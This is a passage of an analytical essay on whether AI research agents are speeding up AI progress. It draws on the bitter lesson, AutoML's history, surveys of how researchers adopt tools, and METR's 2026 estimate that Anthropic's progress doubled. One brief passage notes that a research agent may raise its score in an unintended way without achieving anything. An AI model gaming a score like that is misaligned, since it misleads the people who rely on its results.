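
Two months after Sutton's essay, Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) applied similar reasoning to AI research itself. In computer vision, people had first written whole systems by hand. Then they designed only the features and let the computer learn how to combine them, and from about 2012 they let it learn the features too. Clune expected computers to learn architectures and learning algorithms as well. Architecture search had already produced record results on CIFAR and ImageNet. It took a lot of computation, but he pointed out that training deep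 networks had also taken a lot in 2010.

Clune proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would search for architectures and learning algorithms and generate their own training environments. Citing Sutton, he thought this approach was more likely than building AI by hand to produce general AI first, though he was very uncertain.

Later progress fit this view poorly, because AI companies gained far more by enlarging the transformer, which people had designed by hand in 2017, than anyone gained by searching for a replacement. Yet the success of large transformers also fits Sutton's lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computation to learn. AutoML used its computation mostly for search. Sutton recommends both learning and search but gives no rule for choosing between them.

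The choice between search and learning matters because they compete for the same hardware. Zoph and Le's 2016 search trained 12,800 networks, and the same compute could have given one network 12,800 times as much training. Most of that extra training would have been wasted because there were only 50,000 small images to learn from, so a search made sense. A language model can train on a large part of the internet, so it keeps improving with extra training compute for much longer. AutoML probably declined partly because the field moved to problems where learning was the better use of compute.

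Clune's prediction isn't refuted, however. He expected hand-built systems to stay ahead in the near to middle term and search to replace hand design over "years and decades". The reinforcement-learning rules that Google DeepMind's system discovered in 2025 are the sort of result he had in mind.

### AutoML's built-in knowledge

One argument for the forecasts uses the bitter lesson to explain AutoML's disappointing record. Methods with human knowledge built in tend to stop improving, and AutoML's search spaces consisted largely of human designs. Agents depend much less on such spaces, so that record should count for little against them.

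The premise about search spaces is sound, as NASNet's set of familiar operations showed. But AutoML-Zero removed most of the human knowledge and then needed trillions of trials to rediscover textbook methods. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson’s Bitter Lesson*, a reply to Sutton, makes the general point that throwing away what people and nature have already learned saves nothing, because learning it again takes computation.

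Language-model agents are free of AutoML's narrow search spaces, but the bitter lesson doesn't support that conclusion. They are free of them because they have more human knowledge than NASNet had. Sutton wanted agents that can "discover like we can", not ones that "contain what we have discovered", and a language-model agent does some of both. If anything, the lesson favors AutoML-Zero, given enough computation and an unspecified amount of time.

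### Agents as search and learning

A bolder argument is that research agents are an instance of search and learning. They get their abilities from large-scale training, and they do research by trying many things and keeping what works. More computation makes the models better and allows more attempts. Cheaper chips don't increase the number of human researchers, so the lesson implies that agents will overtake them.

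But nearly the same argument applied to AutoML in 2019, and Clune made it. Anyone who uses it for agents has to explain why it should work this time. One reasonable explanation is that an agent gets better at searching whenever companies train a better language model, whereas the 2016 controller started from nothing in each search and learned only from that search's scores. But this explanation relies on facts about language models that aren't part of the bitter lesson.

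The argument also assumes that agents make good use of extra computation while they work, but in July 2026 METR described them as weak at this. On its account, agents outperform people when the budget for a problem is small, but people do better when it is large, because the returns to further spending fall faster for agents. METR calls the budget at which the two perform equally the agent's "expenditure horizon". Chess in the 1990s was different, because more computation helped the machine most.

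In METR's examples, which are tests from 2024 and 2025, returns on spending diminish faster for agents than for people. METR expects this pattern to end at some point. If it ended across all of frontier AI research, people would no longer overtake agents at any budget, and METR notes that many definitions would then count AI research as automated. The bitter lesson gives no indication of when that would happen.

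Clune raises another objection in his own paper. He argues that a search for a very ambitious goal usually gets stuck if it only follows a score, because the steps that lead to a breakthrough often look like no progress. The microwave oven, for example, came out of work on radar, and rewarding engineers for heating food slightly faster would not have produced it. This problem would limit agents that pursue one score more than agents that can take steps that don't improve the score when they have a reason to.

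### Whether compute matters more than ideas

Skeptics can use the bitter lesson against the forecasts. If AI progress comes mainly from computation, and agents mainly produce ideas and code, then automating that work should speed up progress less than the forecasts assume.

Pandey (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously* that the idea of AI improving its own algorithms without end "forgets the Bitter Lesson". He says anyone who sets a few agents to work on pre-training experiments will soon run out of GPUs. He would rather have AI work on the science behind cheaper computing and energy. His employer, Periodic Labs, is building automated laboratories for that purpose, so he has a stake in the claim.

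Sutton contrasted computation with built-in human knowledge, not with research ideas in general. The transformer was a research idea, and it was valuable because it made more computation useful. It is also hard to separate the contributions of ideas and compute in the historical record. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms came from growing compute budgets, which made a few existing ideas more valuable. That makes compute essential, but it also means that a single good idea can be very valuable.

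Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a way to make the dispute precise. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which it improves, and *C* the capability of AI models. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in *Y* when *X* rises by 1%. With human labor and compute held constant, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating if

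$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first term covers the effect of past progress on further progress. It is usually well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The second term is AI's contribution, which arises because better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models improve algorithms faster. Suppose the first term is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.6%. The total is then 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6), or 0.8. Because this is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. If experiments need compute that agents can't supply, the 0.6 would be smaller.

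Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the gain per point at roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. Below the threshold, agents may still contribute a lot to research, but they can't yet keep progress accelerating without more people or more compute.

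Both numbers are uncertain, and the balance between compute and ideas may also change. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026. If he is right, ideas are becoming more valuable just as agents are learning to produce them. He now runs a company that depends on finding new ideas, so he has a stake too.

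### Language models and human text

Sutton himself doubts that the bitter lesson favors language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Patel, he said that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, research agents built on language models would be another approach that worked well for a while and then stopped improving.

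Patel asked why companies couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge had "always turned out to be bad" in practice. He speculated that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

Go supports Sutton's argument. AlphaGo began by learning from human games, and AlphaZero beat it without learning from any. But AlphaGo was already better than any human player. So language models could likewise automate AI research before a different kind of AI replaces them, if one ever does.

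Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, agrees with part of Sutton's criticism. People write the text that language models learn from, and engineers choose the tasks for reinforcement learning. But Karpathy doubts that anything complex learns from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within a few dozen minutes because evolution gave it a head start. It could never learn that quickly by twitching its muscles at random and seeing what worked. He calls pre-training "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give a model a starting point that reinforcement learning can improve.

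Reinforcement learning has already weakened Sutton's objection that language models have no goal and therefore no way to tell right from wrong. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical review of the interview, points out that developers train reasoning models to reach correct answers, not to predict what a person would write. Pandey recalls that in early 2025, as OpenAI put more compute into this kind of training, its models mastered all their training tasks every few weeks.

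Sutton accepted that a system can have a goal in mathematics, but he thinks the physical world is different because an agent there has to learn what its actions lead to. AI research lies somewhere between the two. Nobody can deduce the result of a training run, but an agent with enough compute can do thousands of runs and read the results. Most agents still can't learn permanently from those runs, because their weights stay fixed while they work.

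Human knowledge also enters language models through reinforcement learning. Beren Millidge, quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, writes that companies pay doctors, PhDs and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and example answers. He compares this to the era of expert systems, when programmers turned experts' rules into code, and it made him expect slightly slower progress. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* argues that scaling has made AI more dependent on human knowledge. Language models learn from text that people have to write, whereas chess programs can generate their own games.

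On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton called training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Khurram Javed, who founded a company with him to build agents that learn from experience, asked who would generate such data if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on vacation. Research agents are a possible answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that substantially improved an early version of a stronger model. People had still chosen the ten failures the data was meant to fix, so Javed's point applies more to choosing goals than to generating data.

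### When an agent finds a better training method

Suppose an agent runs thousands of experiments and discovers a way to train language models with half the compute. It isn't obvious whether to credit computation or ideas for this success.

Anthropic's experiment on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), comes close to a real example. The agents' winning method is an idea, just as it would be if a person had found it. But the agents found it by using computation, so it counts as a success for computation by Sutton's standard that the search for good approximations should be "by our methods, not by us".

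Forecasters have to count the discovery as either computation or an idea. If it counts as computation, it supports the argument that agents are the next instance of the bitter lesson, and it undermines the skeptics' argument because computation can then produce ideas. If it counts as an idea, the skeptics can still say that ideas matter less than compute, but they have to explain why halving the compute needed for training is less useful than doubling the number of GPUs.

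The size of the gain is more informative than the label. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, halving the compute a model needs is equivalent to about six months of growth, or more if the saving increases with scale, as it did for the transformer. Several such discoveries may also save less together than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, the total gain was 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold.

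The compute used by the search also counts. An agent that uses a tenth of a training run's compute to halve what that run needs saves compute overall, but if the search uses as much compute as ten full runs, people have to use the resulting method many times to make up for it.

### A generalization with no time scale

Sutton drew his lesson from a few fields that he chose because they illustrate it, and he didn't count the cases in which human knowledge kept its advantage. Those fields also have reliable measures of success, which research often lacks. Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, points out that chess has airtight rules, so it doesn't matter if a program wins in a way nobody intended. A research agent that raises its score in an unintended way may have achieved nothing.

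The lesson does give forecasters reason to prefer methods that keep improving as computation gets cheaper, and not to assume that a human skill is safe because machines have failed at it so far. It is much less useful for a forecast with a date, such as Clark's, which runs to the end of 2028. Sutton writes only of "the long run", and in his examples Go took 20 years longer than chess.

Automated research might also remove the difference in cost trends that the lesson depends on. In Sutton's examples, methods built on human knowledge fall behind because computation gets cheaper every year and human effort doesn't. Patel asked him whether hand-crafted solutions might make sense again once there are millions of automated researchers, whose numbers grow as fast as computation does. Sutton first questioned the premise, then played down the lesson, calling it an observation about 70 years of history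 that need not apply to the next 70.

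## Whether researchers use the tools

Sutton's lesson is about the long run, but researchers' daily choices are a useful test of which tools help now. Experts know what the work requires, and when they are free to choose, they tend to keep the tools that save them time.

The test can mislead in both directions. If a tool takes four hours to set up and saves one hour per project, a researcher with three projects is right to ignore it, even though it works. Heavy use, meanwhile, doesn't prove that research goes faster, because training runs may still take just as long.

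### How people tuned their models

Bouthillier and Varoquaux surveyed researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, and got response rates of 36% and 49%. According to Varoquaux's summary, researchers tuned hyperparameters for the vast majority of papers with experiments, but for almost half of these they did it by hand. For most of the others they used grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each setting.

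The searches were also small. Authors typically tuned three to five settings and trained fewer than 50 models. Testing every combination of three values for each of four settings would take 81 training runs. Varoquaux thinks the cost of training is the most likely reason the searches were so small.

Grid search fits a broad definition of AutoML, since a program runs and scores the trials, but it doesn't use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. At most about a quarter of the authors who tuned can have used anything more advanced. TPE, the classical tuner that matched a strong agent in Ferreira and colleagues' test, had been available for eight years by then.

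Surveys of teams that build software with machine learning found wider use. *AutoML Adoption in ML Software* (van der Blom, Serban and colleagues, 2021) reports 307 answers to a question about automatic model selection and hyperparameter optimization. Of these teams, 8% had adopted it completely, 26% mostly, 35% partially and 31% not at all. In a second survey, with 67 responses, fewer teams used automated design of a model's structure, which includes architecture search.

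*AutoML adoption in software engineering for machine learning*, by van der Blom, Hoos and colleagues, reports that adoption was highest in research laboratories, closely followed by technology companies. More than 70% of teams in both groups used AutoML at least partially, but fewer than 10% used it fully, so many experts used it for only part of their work. Teams with more than two years of experience also used it more than most newer teams, which fits poorly with Pichai's hope that AutoML would mainly help people without a PhD.

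Public code suggests they used it for similar purposes. Majidi, Openja and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Automated Machine Learning Tools*, found 21,981 projects on GitHub that used such tools in December 2021. Optuna and HyperOpt, which both tune hyperparameters, were the most used tools. The study looked only for projects that used AutoML, so it can't show what share of all projects did.

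*Exploring Hyperparameter Usage and Tuning in Machine Learning Research* (Simon, Kolyada and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,000 code repositories that accompanied research papers. Researchers had left most of the available hyperparameters untouched and set the others to constant values. But they may have chosen those constants through careful tuning that the code doesn't record, so the finding is only weak evidence about how often they tuned.

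### Why people tuned by hand

Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, interviewed 20 people who worked with machine learning and surveyed 71. More of the survey participants had used manual tuning than any other method, but Bayesian optimization came second, and only about 15% had used just one method. So most of those who tuned by hand knew of at least one alternative. The interviewees gave these reasons for tuning by hand or with grid search:

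- An automated method needed extra code and more work to run on a shared cluster.
- Long searches took too much compute, which colleagues also wanted.
- Changing settings by hand taught them how the model behaved.
- People who knew a model well thought they could find good settings without a long search.
- Two academics would have had to explain Bayesian optimization in their papers, because it was uncommon in their fields.

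Other studies also cite a loss of control. *AutoML in The Wild* (2023) lists privacy and a lack of transparency and customization among the main obstacles. One of the two people van der Blom and colleagues interviewed in 2021 said that when an AutoML tool fails, it is hard to tell whether the data or a bug caused the failure. In later interviews, summarized in *AutoML Adoption* (van der Blom, Serban and colleagues, 2023), interviewees again mentioned high computing costs and a wish to understand the system.

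These samples are small and consist of volunteers, but the participants gave consistent reasons. Their reasons also suggest that they cared about more than saving time. In Hasebrook and colleagues' survey, 69% of participants said one of their goals in tuning was to understand the model better. A tuner can find better settings but leave a researcher knowing less about why they work.

### Agents at the companies that sell them

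Anthropic claims that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts production lines that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its records don't capture some of Claude's work, and because the lines not credited to Claude include code that ordinary programs generated.

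Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The figure depends heavily on which code is counted. Chief executive Dario Amodei had earlier said that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of the company's teams, but *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code across the whole company. Even an accurate share of lines doesn't measure AI's share of the work, because people still direct the agents and review what they write.

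OpenAI claims that by mid-August 2026, the median researcher in its research organization was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. It also reports that agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked before June, but by August ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

OpenAI counts everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Running time is also a loose measure of work, since an agent may spend hours watching a training run.

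A side effect that OpenAI describes may be better evidence. Researchers began to post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help and, as far as the company knows, did not post them in another channel staffed by people instead. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments had fewer visitors, and one of those teams stopped holding office hours. An employer can push its staff to use a product, but that alone would not make them need less help from colleagues.

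### Use elsewhere

Outside these companies, agents are much less common. The Next Web and Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) give figures from OpenAI's study of Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covers 868 scientists who write code, mostly at American universities.

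| Group | When | Use of agents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employees | June 2026 | Nearly 98% used Codex |
| Active users of ChatGPT or Codex at other organizations | June 2026 | About 17% used Codex |
| Social scientists | February–March 2026 | 20% had adopted coding agents |
| Scientists who code with AI | July–August 2025 | 3% named Claude Code or Cursor as their main AI tool |

The rows differ in what was measured and when, and the first three come from companies that sell agents. In August 2025, only about 40% of OpenAI's employees used Codex, and almost nobody at other organizations did, so the 3% from that summer may be a poor guide to scientists' use now. O'Brien and colleagues also had only 57 participants from computer and information fields, though they used AI for coding much more often than the rest.

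In OpenAI's study, Codex produced 99.8% of the tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that the company's employees generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined. The share of people who use agents is easier to interpret, because agents write far more per request than chatbots. If an agent uses 100,000 tokens on a task and a chatbot uses 500 on an answer, someone who asks the chatbot two questions for every five agent tasks generates 99.8% of their tokens with the agent.

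*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that coding agents were "already ubiquitous" in its sample of new projects and had written many of them almost entirely. However, a sample of new projects overrepresents projects that use agents, because agents make it easy to start a project. The study also found that some users were extremely active, and a few such users can account for many projects.

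There is little independent evidence about machine-learning researchers specifically. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, but the sample was not limited to machine learning. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading AI researchers in August and September 2025, mainly about what they expected to happen. A survey comparable to the 2019–2020 conference survey would ask authors what they used agents for in a particular paper.

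METR also found evidence of demand by accident, while running an experiment in which software developers had to do some tasks without AI. In February 2026 it reported that many more developers than before were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Still, turning down paid work means giving up money, so it is stronger evidence than a survey answer. These were software developers, not AI researchers, but they did not work for companies selling agents.

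### What researchers hand over

Anthropic's share of merged code measures engineering. It can't show who chose the experiments or decided what the results meant.

OpenAI's data come closer to answering that. The company sorted the text its agents produced by the phases of AI research on Epoch AI's task list, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, and technical help and monitoring runs had grown notably. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text.

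Counting tokens understates planning, because advice on which of five experiments to run may take a paragraph, while the code for the chosen one takes thousands of lines. But the data are consistent with the companies' accounts, in which people still choose what to pursue. Anthropic also thinks people are better than models at knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. One of its employees says people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them.

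People and agents therefore seem to share the work of interpreting experiments, with agents producing much of the analysis and people deciding whether to believe it. Heavy use of agents does not prove that people make this decision well. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, the best single predictor of how productive scientists felt with AI was how many lines of generated code they accepted at once.

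### A fair comparison with AutoML

Comparing authors who tuned by hand in 2019 with a company whose agents write 80% of its code exaggerates the difference in tool use, for several reasons.

The conference survey covered authors from many institutions, while the most impressive figures for agents come from two companies that build them. The gap is much smaller if we compare the share of research teams that used AutoML at least partially, over 70%, with the share of OpenAI employees who use Codex, nearly 98%.

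A general tool also has more chances to be useful. Anyone who asks an agent to fix one plot counts as a user, while a tuner is useful only to people who have settings to tune and the resources to run the trials. Counting users therefore favors agents, even if each user gains little.

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are also strongly encouraged to use agents. Axios notes that OpenAI's use is meant to show what happens when barriers such as cost, access and training mostly disappear. Cost and setup were among the main reasons people gave for not using AutoML. With free compute and a colleague to install the tuner, more researchers in 2019 would surely have used one.

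Finally, surveys miss some automation because people no longer notice it. For example, the standard library scikit-learn has versions of several models that set one of their own parameters by testing values on held-back data. In van der Blom and colleagues' second survey, more than 20% of teams said they automated the choice of input features only implicitly, for instance by using deep learning. A researcher who downloads EfficientNet and adjusts its learning rate by hand would report manual tuning, although an automated search run by somebody else designed part of the network. Agents may now add to this hidden use by running classical tuners, as Brunzema and colleagues' Sara does.

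These corrections shrink the gap but probably don't close it. In about 15 months, agents went from writing almost none of Anthropic's merged code to writing most of it, whereas more than half of the research groups that adopted AutoML only ever used part of what it could do. Agents also raise some of the same worries. One Anthropic employee writes of days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." People valued understanding in 2022 too, but they often seem willing to give some of it up when they use agents, presumably because they get more in return.

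Low uptake may be one reason AutoML's payoff was modest, but agents don't have that problem at the leading companies. Skeptics can therefore no longer use AutoML to predict that experts will try agents and then go back to working as before. AutoML's record still counts against inferring much faster progress from wide use, because most research teams surveyed used AutoML for something and the field as a whole changed little.

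## Whether AI progress has become faster

Wide use of agents matters to a forecast only if it makes AI improve faster. Nobody measured whether AutoML had that effect, but METR has tried to measure it for agents. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI.

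### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount and AI use. The team interviewed about 15 employees but did not ask to try the unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free for the work. Anthropic had offered one team member a job, which that person declined, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed the team member's work.

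The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to put many models and benchmarks on one scale. The index assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting these parameters to all the known scores lets the index compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks, as long as those sets overlap.

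Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for the uncertainty in each model's score.

The choice of scale adds more uncertainty. Any scale depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and a different assumption can stretch its top end, which makes recent progress look faster. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

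When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speedup, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The trend also depends on a small number of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, with the same pace before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. Two of the unreleased models seem to be versions of public ones, so they may add little independent evidence.

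Most of METR's team settled on a doubling but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. They also based this judgment on evidence they could not publish.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Its stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

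Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the conclusion, but they know that people who saw the hidden evidence, and whom Anthropic wasn't paying, reached a number close to the one from the benchmarks. The hidden evidence therefore probably didn't strongly contradict the index. It could still be interpreted in several ways, and METR acknowledges that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine all the evidence.

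### What caused the speedup

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, use the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Anthropic's training runs were already growing before October 2025, so larger runs could explain faster progress only if their growth had also accelerated. Other possible causes are harder to exclude. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

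In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist responded to the assessment with a different explanation. OpenAI's progress on the ordinary public index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so Anthropic may have had the same one-time speedup a year later.

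Epoch AI has also found that reasoning models both raised performance abruptly and made it improve two to three times as fast. OpenAI's faster pace continued after 2024, so a new training method can apparently sustain faster progress for some time without much help from agents.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the fast progress of late 2025. The dispute is about why progress was still fast a year later. The index can't settle this, because a steeper line would fit either explanation, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

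Compute for experiments is another candidate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that if AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing ideas. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

$$\text{labor}^{0.55}\times\text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

If labor and compute both triple, progress also triples, but labor accounts for only 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. However, Anthropic may not have tripled its research compute. And if it bought the extra compute because agents had made compute more useful, AI also caused some of the gain from compute.

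### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research.

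In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

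In the week METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, it announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

The announcement is therefore not a second measurement of a doubling. The threshold and METR's assessment also use different baselines. METR lists as a possibility that March 2024 to October 2025 was a slow period for Anthropic. If it was, twice that pace could be less than twice the company's fastest earlier pace.

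### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be making researchers far more than twice as productive. This is because researchers contribute only part of that progress.

A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Let $g_C$ be the growth rate of training compute and $g_S$ the growth rate of software efficiency before the speedup. Overall progress is their sum. If the total doubles while compute grows as before, the new rate of software progress, $g_S'$, must satisfy

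$$\frac{g_S'}{g_S}=2+\frac{g_C}{g_S}$$

Software has to improve three times as fast if compute and software contributed equally before, or 2.5 times as fast if software contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Software progress needs both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays the same, doubling that speed takes 4 times the labor, and tripling it takes 9 times.

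She thinks the current figure must be higher, perhaps around 10. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further gain takes more work, and AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. She uses "a tenfold uplift" to mean that researchers do everything ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less because they would have to coordinate.

The square root is the weakest step in the calculation. It implies that more labor can always make up for missing compute, though with diminishing returns, and Whitfill and Wu's company data could not establish whether that is true. If compute were a hard limit, no amount of labor could have doubled the pace of progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) therefore treats the speedup as evidence against the strictest bottleneck views. This inference assumes that extra labor caused the speedup,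 so it is weaker if research compute also grew faster.

### Why self-reports mislead

Anthropic's staff report an uplift close to Cotra's figure. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster in October 2026. METR considered this very loose evidence.

Anthropic had earlier given a figure of 4 for Mythos Preview. Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the figure's meaning was unclear and that almost nothing about the survey was public. In May, METR (2026) criticized another staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

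People can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly chose which real tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown is out of date because the tools have improved so much, but developers may still overestimate how much AI helps them. Their estimate of the uplift was about 1.4 times the true figure. Dividing the estimated uplift of 12 by 1.4 gives roughly 8, which would still be huge. But nobody knows whether people err by the same factor when they run many agents at once.

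METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and concluded in February 2026 that AI probably helped developers more than it had a year earlier. It could not estimate how much more, partly because the developers who declined to work without AI may have been those who benefited most from it. METR (2026) also found it hard to time a task when a developer ran several agents at once.

Even an accurate answer about speed can overstate the gain in research. Suppose an agent builds an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken a researcher two days. The task is done many times faster, but the researcher may never have thought the chart worth even one day of work.

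### What the amount of code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate uplift without asking anyone how productive they felt. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that AI helped with nothing else. If code and other work matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of each, so the uplift is

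$$\sqrt{8}\approx 2.8$$

The uplift barely changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other. If they are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. To produce eight times as much code, they would have to write it about 23 times as fast, and the time saved would give an uplift of 2.7. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend more time on code, they would need to code only 4.8 times as fast, and the uplift would be 2.9.

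The larger problem is that each extra line of code may be worth less. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.8 lowers the uplift to about 2.1. If half of the remaining code was also nearly useless, the uplift would be about 1.5. However, Kwa's calculation leaves out AI's help with reading, planning and analysis. He estimated an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

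The table shows what Cotra's assumptions imply for several values of uplift if experiment compute stays the same and if software and training compute contributed equally to progress before agents.

| Labor uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.6 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
| 4 times | 2.0 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 9 times | 3.0 times as fast | 2.0 times as fast |
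| 12 times | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |

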